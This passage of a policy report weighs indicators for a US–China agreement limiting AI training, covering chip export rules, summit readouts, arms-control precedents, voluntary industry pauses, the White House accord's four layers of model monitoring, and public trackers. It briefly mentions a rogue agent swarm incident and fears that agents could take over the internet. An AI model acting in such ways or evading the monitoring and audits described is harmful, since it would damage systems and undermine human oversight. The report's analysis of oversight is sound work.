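The thresholds below are based on what people would lose without AI, because the amount they use it is a poor guide to that loss. They are proposals, and the exact numbers are judgements.

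| Reading | Latest figure | Type of loss | Proposed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential services that can't run safely without AI | No reliable count | Withdrawal | One service fails a 72-hour drill |
| Firms that say AI reduced employment in the past six months | 2.0% in the US, November 2025 to February 2026 | Withdrawal | 10% in any essential sector |
| AI revenue needed, compared with revenue earned | $650 billion a year against $50 billion, late 2025 | Freeze | A stress test in which AI stops improving leaves major banks short of capital |

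A regulator could fill in the first row by listing essential services, such as hospitals, payments, power and water, and asking each operator's staff to keep the service at a safe minimum for three days without AI. The regulator should cut off every AI provider at once, because an operator that switches to another company's model hasn't shown that it can manage without AI.

Drills would also show how quickly a fallback is being lost. Suppose 10% of the people who can do a job without AI leave each year and nobody trains replacements. Half of them remain after ln(0.5) / ln(0.9) = 6.6 years. If the service needs at least half, and training new people takes two years, the trigger point comes 4.6 years after training stops. Regulators could avoid reaching it by requiring operators to keep training some staff to work without AI, whether or not an agreement is likely.

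## Reading the signs of US–China rivalry

A training limit would require Washington and Beijing to admit each other's inspectors, so it matters a lot how hostile they are. Their hostility is hard to judge from the tone of the news. Ng reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that on 18 November 2026 President Xi went to the airport in Shenzhen to welcome President Trump, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power. The two men met the next day, the same day a US rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips took effect.

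It helps to record four kinds of event separately:

- Rhetoric covers speeches, accusations and gestures, which a leader can reverse the next day at little expense.
- Restrictive measures are laws, tariffs and export controls that keep the other side from something it wants.
- Open channels are the hotlines, working groups and scheduled meetings through which officials can talk.
- Substantive commitments are promises to do, or not do, something specific.

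Each entry needs a date and a status showing whether it is a threat, an announcement or a rule in force. For a commitment, the analyst should also note whether both governments have published it and whether either could detect a breach. Combining the entries into one score would lose the most useful information, since the four kinds often move in opposite directions.

### Restrictions in 2026

American chip export controls loosened before they tightened. In January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 to China and began to judge each case, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). At the end of May, it confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences wherever they are, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements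 extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026).

The November rule deals with chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November, though most accounts say the rule was released on the 16th. The bureau's full text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese company a "significant volume" of computing power. Data centres that already do so must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, if they want to continue, or face future export restrictions. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence too, unless they are for an American company. Systems that recommend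 products or videos are exempt from the data-centre rule, and officials will decide licence applications case by case.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they could perform about 10^25 FLOP in a year, less than a tenth of what the largest training runs used in 2025. They would still exceed the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP in under six weeks. The rule therefore obstructs frontier training on rented chips but is far looser than a strict training limit.

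A Chinese company could also rent 700 chips at each of several data centres. If it used the sites together for one training run, they would probably count as linked, because the rule counts sites that share workloads together. Unconnected sites could still run finished models.

A new restriction can appear even when relations haven't worsened. According to the press release for the US rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that US agencies disagreed about issuing it. The rule also came days after a spying scandal involving Nvidia. American domestic politics may explain its timing better than anything Beijing did.

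China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders, and it threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). But on 24 November the same ministry extended the suspension of some of its own restrictions. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that a ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and stricter checks on graphite, will stay on hold until 27 January 2027. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, which is used in semiconductors, so by extending the suspension it gave up a powerful means of retaliation, at least for two months. An analyst should record the threat under rhetoric and the extension under restrictive measures, as a decision not to tighten.

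The extension left in place China's general licensing requirements and its prohibition on exports to the US military, as an analyst points out in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The day after the extension, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity.

Trump's science adviser accused Moonshot of copying from an Anthropic model, which also counts as rhetoric. If Washington put Moonshot on a trade blacklist in response, that would be a restrictive measure.

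### Channels, commitments and two sets of readouts

The September summit in Washington produced an AI dialogue and an incident channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the two sides agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would warrant using the AI channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent still spoke of the two countries as setting up the channel. Its status is therefore "announced" until one side has sent a test message and received a reply.

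Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first session of the US–China AI dialogue in September, and officials scheduled the next for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News. Officials prepared the second session within the framework for trade consultations. This arrangement gives the dialogue senior leaders, but a breakdown in trade talks could stop the AI talks as well. An analyst who counts the two as separate channels will overestimate how much contact would survive a crisis.

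In Shenzhen the leaders may have gone further. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper relying on Xinhua, reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention military decisions.

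| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel (September) | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Next session of the dialogue | By November | In November |
| AI in military decisions (Shenzhen) | Humans always involved, and no autonomy in major actions | AI always under human control, with no mention of military decisions |
| The November chip rule | Closes a way around existing controls | Violates the leaders' understandings |

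The September texts match almost word for word apart from the name of the technology, so the agreement to build a channel is well established. The military agreement is less well established. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the leaders' governments did not include it in any written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. Bessent's version is also ambiguous. He spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", and the first phrase might rule out a missile defence system that fires by itself while the second might allow it.

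By comparison, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement covered much less, but the White House published it, so readers could see what it included. Until Beijing confirms the 2026 agreement, it is best to record it as a reported commitment that neither side can check.

Trump's own remarks suggest both cooperation and rivalry. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as announcing "joint guardrails" with China and telling reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", both on 20 November. Both remarks are rhetoric, and neither should change the other three records.

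The two presidents expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The White House chose deregulation, abundant energy and innovation as the summit's themes, according to Infobae's *Agenda de Sheinbaum en Miami* (2026). As early as July, sources described a pared-down summit as a good backdrop for a Trump–Xi meeting, Patrick reports in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026). Tariffs and the trade truce will probably take up most of the meeting. The AI results worth looking for are a shared definition of an incident, named offices at each end of the channel, and a Chinese text that confirms the military agreement.

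### Why chip controls count twice

Chip controls are a sign of hostility, but they also produce some of what an agreement would need. They keep advanced chips scarce in China, and they create records of where chips are and who uses them.

An analyst should enter the November rule under both rivalry and control of the chip supply. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), American companies that receive chips without a licence in the five listed countries must report every month, and if a data centre won't give information about its customers, its supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use. Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Inspectors enforcing a limit on AI training would want this information.

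The second entry isn't necessarily favourable. The American records belong to Washington and its companies, and Beijing is likely to see them as intelligence on Chinese firms. The rule may also drive some Chinese companies from rented chips to smuggled ones, which are much harder to count. A jump in the price of smuggled servers in China after the February deadline would suggest that buyers had made this switch.

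The same rule also removed a control on exporting the weights of advanced closed models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Washington had never enforced that control, so little changes in practice, but it would need a new rule to stop such exports.

The blocs forming around the US and China are still so loose that membership is a poor guide to which third countries would cooperate with inspectors. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, describes two competing groups: Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on AI supply chains with 26 signatories, and a Chinese-led AI cooperation organisation with 37 members. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, three of the five countries that now need licences, belong to the Chinese group. But Singapore signed the American declaration and needs licences anyway, and Kazakhstan has joined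 both groups.

### Whether to secure a lead first

Anthropic's policy paper recommended a lead of 12 to 24 months over China before serious safety talks. The best argument for this is that a lead protects against cheating. If both countries agree to stop but China secretly continues at the pace the United States had kept before, it will catch up after a time equal to the American lead. With a lead of seven months, roughly the gap in Epoch AI's index in May, inspectors would have to discover the violation and Washington would have to respond within seven months. With a lead of 18 months, slower and less intrusive inspections would be enough. The leader could also use some of the extra time to work on safety, and a rival with little hope of winning might prefer a deal.

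The same calculation is less attractive to China. It would have no lead to protect it if the Americans cheated, so the further behind it was, the better the inspections it would need. The agreement would also keep it in second place. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) describes how steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. Chinese behaviour in 2026 fits this description. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own supply of chips, although he thought it was probably many years behind.

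Securing a lead also takes time. If tighter controls cut China's rate of progress to half of America's, a seven-month lead would grow by six months a year and take nearly two years to reach 18 months. Even at the slowest estimated rate, two years of algorithmic progress would cut the compute needed for a dangerous model ninefold. The United States would have a stronger negotiating position, but the limit under negotiation would be much harder to enforce.

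Whether a lead helps depends on how fast methods improve and on what the leader offers while building it. A government that promises to bargain only after it has won gives its rival a strong reason to race. It can keep some of its advantage and provoke its rival less by publishing its terms from the start, including what China would receive for accepting inspectors.

### Lessons from US–Soviet arms control

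Rivalry by itself doesn't rule out an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union threatened each other with annihilation, yet they set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. In May 1972 President Nixon ordered the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Less than three weeks later he was in Moscow to sign the first agreements on strategic arms, known as SALT I.

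Rivalry can delay an agreement. The talks that led to SALT I were due to start in 1968, but President Johnson called them off when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and they began more than a year later. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 stopped the US Senate from approving the next treaty, SALT II, though both sides largely kept to its limits for several years. A one-year delay would matter more for AI, because a cap on compute weakens quickly.

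The rivals' agreements also depended on what they could check. SALT I limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. The Biological Weapons Convention of the same year had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it with a huge secret weapons programme. The reported agreement on military AI is closer to the convention, since satellites cannot show whether an officer or a program chose a target. A limit on AI training falls between the two, because satellites can detect large data centres but not what the chips inside are doing.

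The record on securing a lead is mixed. SALT I came when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, which supports the view that level rivals bargain more readily. In 1968 the United States began testing missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target. A ban would have been easiest before the tests were finished, because satellites couldn't count the warheads inside a missile. Each side proposed a ban in 1970 that the other rejected. The Americans insisted on inspections on the ground, and the Soviets wanted to leave testing unrestricted. The Soviet Union tested its own version in 1973, ending an American lead of about five years. Henry Kissinger, who had overseen the American negotiations, later said he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

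The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles is better evidence that pressure works. In 1979 NATO decided to station new missiles in Europe while offering talks. Soviet negotiators walked out when the missiles arrived in 1983, but they returned, and the United States and the Soviet Union eventually destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under mutual inspection. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power before the treaty was signed and wanted to reduce military spending, so historians disagree about how much the pressure contributed.

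Nuclear arms control is an imperfect comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons and agreed to limit their number, whereas a limit on AI training would have to stop a technology before anyone has it. Private companies also sell AI to a mass market, which was not true of missiles.

### Slower measures of rivalry

Some indicators change over years, so a single summit affects them less. The number of joint papers by American and Chinese researchers began to decline around 2020, after decades of growth. Open Doors, an annual count by the Institute of International Education, recorded about 372,000 Chinese students in the United States in 2019–20 and about 277,000 in 2023–24. The pandemic and families' choices explain part of that fall, so visa refusals would be a more direct measure of government policy.

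These figures show how many people on each side know the other's work, and designing an inspection system would require such people. The figures lag too far behind events to warn of a crisis, because a paper published this month usually reports on a collaboration that began a year or more ago.

Event databases are quicker. GDELT, for example, uses software to turn news reports into coded events and scores each from −10 (most hostile) to +10 (most cooperative). If the chip rule scored −5 and the Shenzhen meeting +5, the average would be zero, as if nothing had happened. Such databases also depend on how much journalists write about each event. They are useful for comparing years if the analyst looks at hostile and cooperative events separately.

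### Thresholds

Three events would be serious enough to change the judgement about an agreement.

| Event | Incident channel | Shared testing standard | Verified training limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government leaves a serious warning unanswered for 24 hours | Has failed until both sides repair it | Harder: neither side can rely on prompt reports | Harder: disputes over inspections need quick answers |
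| The trade truce collapses | At risk: the same officials handle trade and AI | Stalled while trade talks are suspended | Out of reach until relations recover |
| American and Chinese forces fight each other | May be lost when both sides need it most | Closed | Closed |

The 24-hour limit is a judgement call, and a fast-moving cyberattack might require a one-hour limit. The two governments should send regular test messages, as Washington and Moscow did on their hotline, to find out whether the channel works before a real incident. There is reason to doubt that it would, because China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

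The truce expires on 10 January 2027, along with tariff relief and China's pause on additional rare earth controls. The threshold for collapse is either government reimposing tariffs or controls that the truce had suspended. A missed deadline alone shouldn't count, because negotiators often finish late. The second date to check is 27 January, when the minerals suspension ends. The new Congress will also have taken office by then, and an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* expects Democrats to press for stricter chip controls.

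Armed conflict would come too late to serve as a trigger point. An earlier sign would be Beijing or Washington cutting off military talks. China did so in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and didn't agree to resume them until November 2023. A testing standard might need 18 months of preparation before a closed model first becomes dangerous, and an interruption that long would use up most of that time.

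## Reading the signs that political will is growing

Governments can rarely undo the spread of chips, models and training methods, but political will can recover within weeks. The political scientist John Kingdon explained how in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on 247 interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three largely independent processes: officials come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and the public mood or the people in office change. When the three coincide, a policy window opens, and someone with a proposal ready can push it through. Some windows open on schedule, such as after an election, and others open after a disaster. They close when attention moves on, when officials think they have dealt with the problem, or when nobody has a workable proposal.

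A policy window covers only the political half of a coordination window. Kingdon also studied a single government, but an agreement between the United States and China needs a window to be open in both countries at once. If each window were open 10% of the time, independently of the other, both would be open only 1% of the time. A shock that hits both countries together makes the windows much more likely to overlap.

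### What past crises produced

Wilkinson and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI. They think governments are unlikely to agree in advance because the United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes and gains little from international limits, while China can't accept inspections that expose model weights and training methods. Regulators are also short of money and expertise. The Chatham House study notes that the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion.

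To find out when a crisis overcomes such obstacles, the study compares three:

- The financial crisis of 2007–08 hit every major economy at once. Governments made the G20 their main forum for economic coordination, replaced an existing committee with the stronger Financial Stability Board, and agreed on new capital rules for banks.
- The WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyber crises, but little international governance followed, because no international body had the authority to act.
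- COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, yet it produced little lasting international machinery. Governments blamed each other, many people distrusted the experts, and the World Health Organization couldn't enforce its advice.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting agreement if it harms all the major powers alike, people agree on what caused it, a trusted body can act quickly, and coordinating institutions already exist. The size of the disaster matters less, since COVID-19 was by far the deadliest of the three cases. However, three cases can't establish a general rule, especially when the conditions were drawn from those same cases.

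Because attention soon fades, the study recommends that governments draft treaties in advance, in separate modules, so that negotiators can pick the parts that fit the crisis. One precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which extended the Montreal Protocol to another group of chemicals. An American-led draft had existed for years before enough governments were ready to sign.

The study also recommends agreeing on "red lines" that would trigger emergency procedures, and giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in a crisis. Developers would build ways to shut their models down. Governments would rehearse with simulated crises and prepare to investigate causes jointly, so they don't argue about blame as they did over COVID-19.

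### From the employees' letter to the White House accord

The second half of 2026 partly tests whether political will is growing, because many calls to slow AI development followed the Hugging Face incident in July. The responses fall into three groups: statements, voluntary commitments (promises or measures that a company can drop without legal penalty), and binding acts, which a court or regulator can enforce.

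The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July. Its signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder notes that they asked for the ability to brake but did not call for a stop. According to the letter, competitive pressure keeps companies and countries from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that everyone slowed down.

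Some companies did pause. OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Anthropic announced in August that it had suspended outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a wider pause in training its latest models, the Associated Press reported.

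A pause is better evidence of will than a letter because companies give something up when they pause. They gave up little in the two-week pause, however. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, even two weeks without any progress would have set them back about half a point. Each company also decided for itself when to resume.

On 4 September the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws urged AI companies to go further. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development are "likely the only mechanisms" that could prevent a catastrophe. They had already passed binding rules and still thought the companies needed to coordinate.

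Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He uses "pacing" to mean giving developers enough time to make each model safe, with outsiders confirming that it is, rather than halting training. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one in July could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak to show the faults that researchers now need to study. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

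The essay also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed support. On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, according to the Associated Press. Binding anyone would have required a resolution, which either the United States or China could veto.

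Six days later, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an external auditor, and have an independent committee of its board review the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

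The companies will choose their own auditors, which gives an auditor a reason to avoid upsetting its client. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the financial crisis, because banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though her firm sells accredited AI assessments and so has an interest in the answer.

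### What has followed since October

President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-October that the force had adopted its charter. On 3 December its members met the accord's signatories and set deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January too.

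| Event | Class |
|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Statement |
| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, July to September | Voluntary commitment |
| Amodei's essay and the replies, September | Statement, with a voluntary commitment by two companies to admit evaluators |
| UN Security Council briefing, September | Statement |
| White House accord, September | Voluntary commitment |
| Paris declaration, November | Voluntary commitment |
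| Deadlines under the accord, December | Voluntary commitment |

None of the seven is binding. The US government used binding powers during these months, but for other purposes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, opened an investigation that Baker Botts expects to compel testimony and documents from AI companies. The November chip rule is also binding, but it targets Chinese companies and doesn't limit what American companies may build.

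Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in September that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) says the bill would stop states from adding their own requirements in these areas, although one of the bill's sponsors now wants to let stricter state laws stand. Passing the original version could leave some states with less power over developers than they have now.

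These months fit the Chatham House argument fairly well. The cause of the July incident was clear and cybersecurity has respected experts, but the known victims were a few companies, the damage was small, and China had little reason to feel harmed. The argument would therefore predict a response mainly inside the United States, which is largely what happened, apart from the planned incident channel with China. This is a weak test, however, because Wilkinson and colleagues allow for limited coordination in narrow areas, so almost any outcome short of a binding treaty would have fitted.

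### Evidence against growing will

Alberto recounts that President Trump justified his refusal to back a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". When the White House unveiled the industry accord, the vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Besides the attack in the *Global Times*, Alberto reports that President Xi said Amodei's proposal came from a "Cold War playbook". An analyst should look for those words in a Foreign Ministry transcript before recording them as China's position, because a second-hand quotation in a newsletter is weak evidence and a state newspaper can be harsher than the diplomats.

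Some companies objected as well. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the leading companies' request for relief from competition law a cartel in disguise. Days before the essay appeared, Nvidia's Jensen Huang had argued that AI companies stress security problems to sell security products. The investor David Sacks, a frequent critic of Amodei, asked why companies that want to slow down don't simply do so.

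Sacks is partly right, since OpenAI's pause shows that a company can stop for two weeks on its own. But if it stopped for a year, rivals could use the time to overtake it. Altman takes a middle position and says companies can begin work on shared safety standards without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a different objection. He accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but doesn't trust the companies to police themselves. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His doubts are about who should set the pace, so they count against relying on voluntary commitments but not against a binding limit.

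### What voters think

Opinion polls show broad concern about AI, but people who are concerned may not support a particular agreement. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned, more excited, or equally both. Half were more concerned, and 10% were more excited. The concerned share had jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and then stayed roughly level, so public concern can rise sharply without leading to a binding international limit.

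A poll question is more useful when it includes a trade-off. In spring 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. But the question didn't mention China, and some people might answer differently if they thought only their own country would slow down.

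Both polls predate the events of 2026, so they can't show whether those events changed anyone's mind. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in November's midterm elections said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. That result combines two issues, and a voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may have no view on training limits.

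The election may have opened one of Kingdon's scheduled windows. The Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Even if they all voted together, they would need 4 Republican senators to end a filibuster, and 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a presidential veto. A treaty would need 67 Senate votes if every senator took part, and a president willing to negotiate it. The Democrats also haven't agreed on how to handle AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel because it would take over part of their work.

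### The danger of waiting for a crisis

The crisis that persuades governments to act may be irreversible, such as the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Wilkinson and colleagues don't want a crisis and call their approach second-best.

A crisis can also push states to race. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the United States expanded its missile programmes and within a year had created NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA. If an AI system disabled a country's banks, the government might likewise decide that it needed stronger AI to defend itself, especially if it suspected that a rival was responsible.

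Suppose there is an 80% chance that the world can recover from the first serious crisis, a 50% chance that governments then cooperate instead of racing, and a 60% chance that the agreement they want is still enforceable. Waiting for a crisis would then work 24% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6). If preparation raised the chance of cooperation to 70% and the chance of enforceability to 80%, waiting would work about 45% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why Barnett, who wants governments to act early, and Wilkinson and colleagues, who expect them to act late, can recommend much of the same work. Governments would need tested inspection tools in either case.

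Smaller incidents might open a window for coordination at less risk. The Cuban missile crisis, for example, led to the Washington–Moscow hotline without a nuclear war. But people can get used to small incidents, and each one that passes without lasting harm may make the next warning easier to ignore.

### From will to capacity

Political will is useful only if governments turn it into people, tools and legal powers before attention fades. These can all be checked.

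| Reading | Position in early December 2026 | Evidence of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| External auditors | Companies are to hire them by 31 December | An auditor reports a serious fault and the company delays a model because of it |
| Government inspectors | The accord provides for none | A legislature pays for them and gives them the right to enter data centres |
| Verification tools | Prototypes and demonstrations | A tool works in a commercial data centre while skilled testers try to fool it |
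| Federal law on frontier developers | The FRONTIER Act is pending | Congress passes a law with penalties and money for enforcement |
| Treaty text | Researchers have written drafts | American and Chinese officials negotiate over the same draft |

Money shouldn't be the main obstacle to hiring inspectors. Five hundred inspectors at an assumed $400,000 each, including equipment and travel, would cost $200 million a year, about 0.04% of the Chatham House study's $527 billion estimate of capital spending. If governments say they are worried but still don't pay for inspectors, they more likely lack will than money. Recruiting and training inspectors could take a year or two, so governments would have to start before they had an agreement to enforce.

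## Checking what public trackers miss

A government waiting for a trigger point would need data showing that it had been reached. A few organisations publish most of the regular statistics on AI, and each covers only part of the data needed for the three example agreements.

Epoch AI keeps databases of AI models, chip ownership and large data centres. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks how difficult a task AI agents can complete. Microsoft estimates the share of people in each country who use AI, and the Anthropic Economic Index analyses what people do with Anthropic's Claude models. Stanford University's AI Index reports on the whole field each year. Academic researchers have mapped where AI chips are.

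| Tracker | What it counts | How | How often | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Models and their training compute, chip owners, large data centres | Papers, company accounts, building permits, satellite images | Continually | Mostly philanthropic grants |
| METR | Length of task that an agent completes half the time | Agents attempt tasks with known or estimated human times | Irregularly | Mostly philanthropies |
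| Microsoft | Share of working-age people using generative AI | Data from its own software, scaled up to each country | Every three to six months | Microsoft |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Use of Claude, by country and type of task | Software sorts a sample of conversations | Every few months | Anthropic |
| Stanford AI Index | Research, investment, laws, public opinion | Mostly other organisations' data | Yearly | Stanford and sponsors, which have included Google and OpenAI |
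| Chip maps | Places that host AI chips | Cloud companies' lists of locations, public records | One-off papers | Universities and research grants |

Microsoft and Anthropic both sell AI. METR takes no money from AI companies but does accept free computing credits, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* It also needs the companies' permission to test a model before release. Epoch has done paid work for the industry on its FrontierMath benchmark, which OpenAI funded.

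The chip maps are the least complete. A 2025 dataset by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues lists about 500 AI supercomputers, which they estimate make up only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. Researchers at Oxford instead checked where the big cloud companies offer AI chips and found them in only about 30 countries. That method misses chips that companies keep for their own use.

### Why two trackers rank countries differently

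Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3% in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1%. Norway came third, and Ireland came fourth with 48.4%, according to Digital Watch's *Worldwide AI adoption surges, new report shows*. The United States, where companies build most of the leading models, came 21st with 31.3%.

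The Anthropic Economic Index puts the United States much nearer the top. It divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use. In the September 2025 edition, Israel scored about 7, Singapore 4.6 and the United States 3.6.

The figures differ mainly because Microsoft counts people and Anthropic counts use. Suppose 60% of adults in one country each ask an AI model one question a week, and 30% of adults in another each ask ten. Microsoft would report 60% for the first country and 30% for the second. If all the questions went to Claude, Anthropic would give the second country a score five times as high. Anthropic's data also covers only Claude, which is especially popular with programmers and which Anthropic doesn't sell in China.

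Microsoft's figures also have gaps. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* explains that the company adjusts its own usage data for each country's devices, internet access and population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) warns that the resulting estimates cover only selected websites and apps, so they omit AI built into office software, and that they are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China. Where Microsoft has too little data for a country, it uses the regional average. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that several countries in Sub-Saharan Africa therefore have identical values.

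A rough check suggests Microsoft's world figure of 17.8% may be too low. There are about 5.3 billion people aged 15 to 64, so 17.8% is about 940 million users. ChatGPT alone passed a billion weekly users in August. Growth since March explains part of the gap, and OpenAI may count some people twice, but Microsoft's figure is supposed to include every major AI product.

Neither ranking measures dependence. Anthropic's comes a little closer, because it shows which tasks people hand over.

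### When METR's scale ran out

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve of success against task length. It needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks that it completes to place the 50% point. Once an agent completes nearly all the tasks, the upper end of the curve is mostly guesswork.

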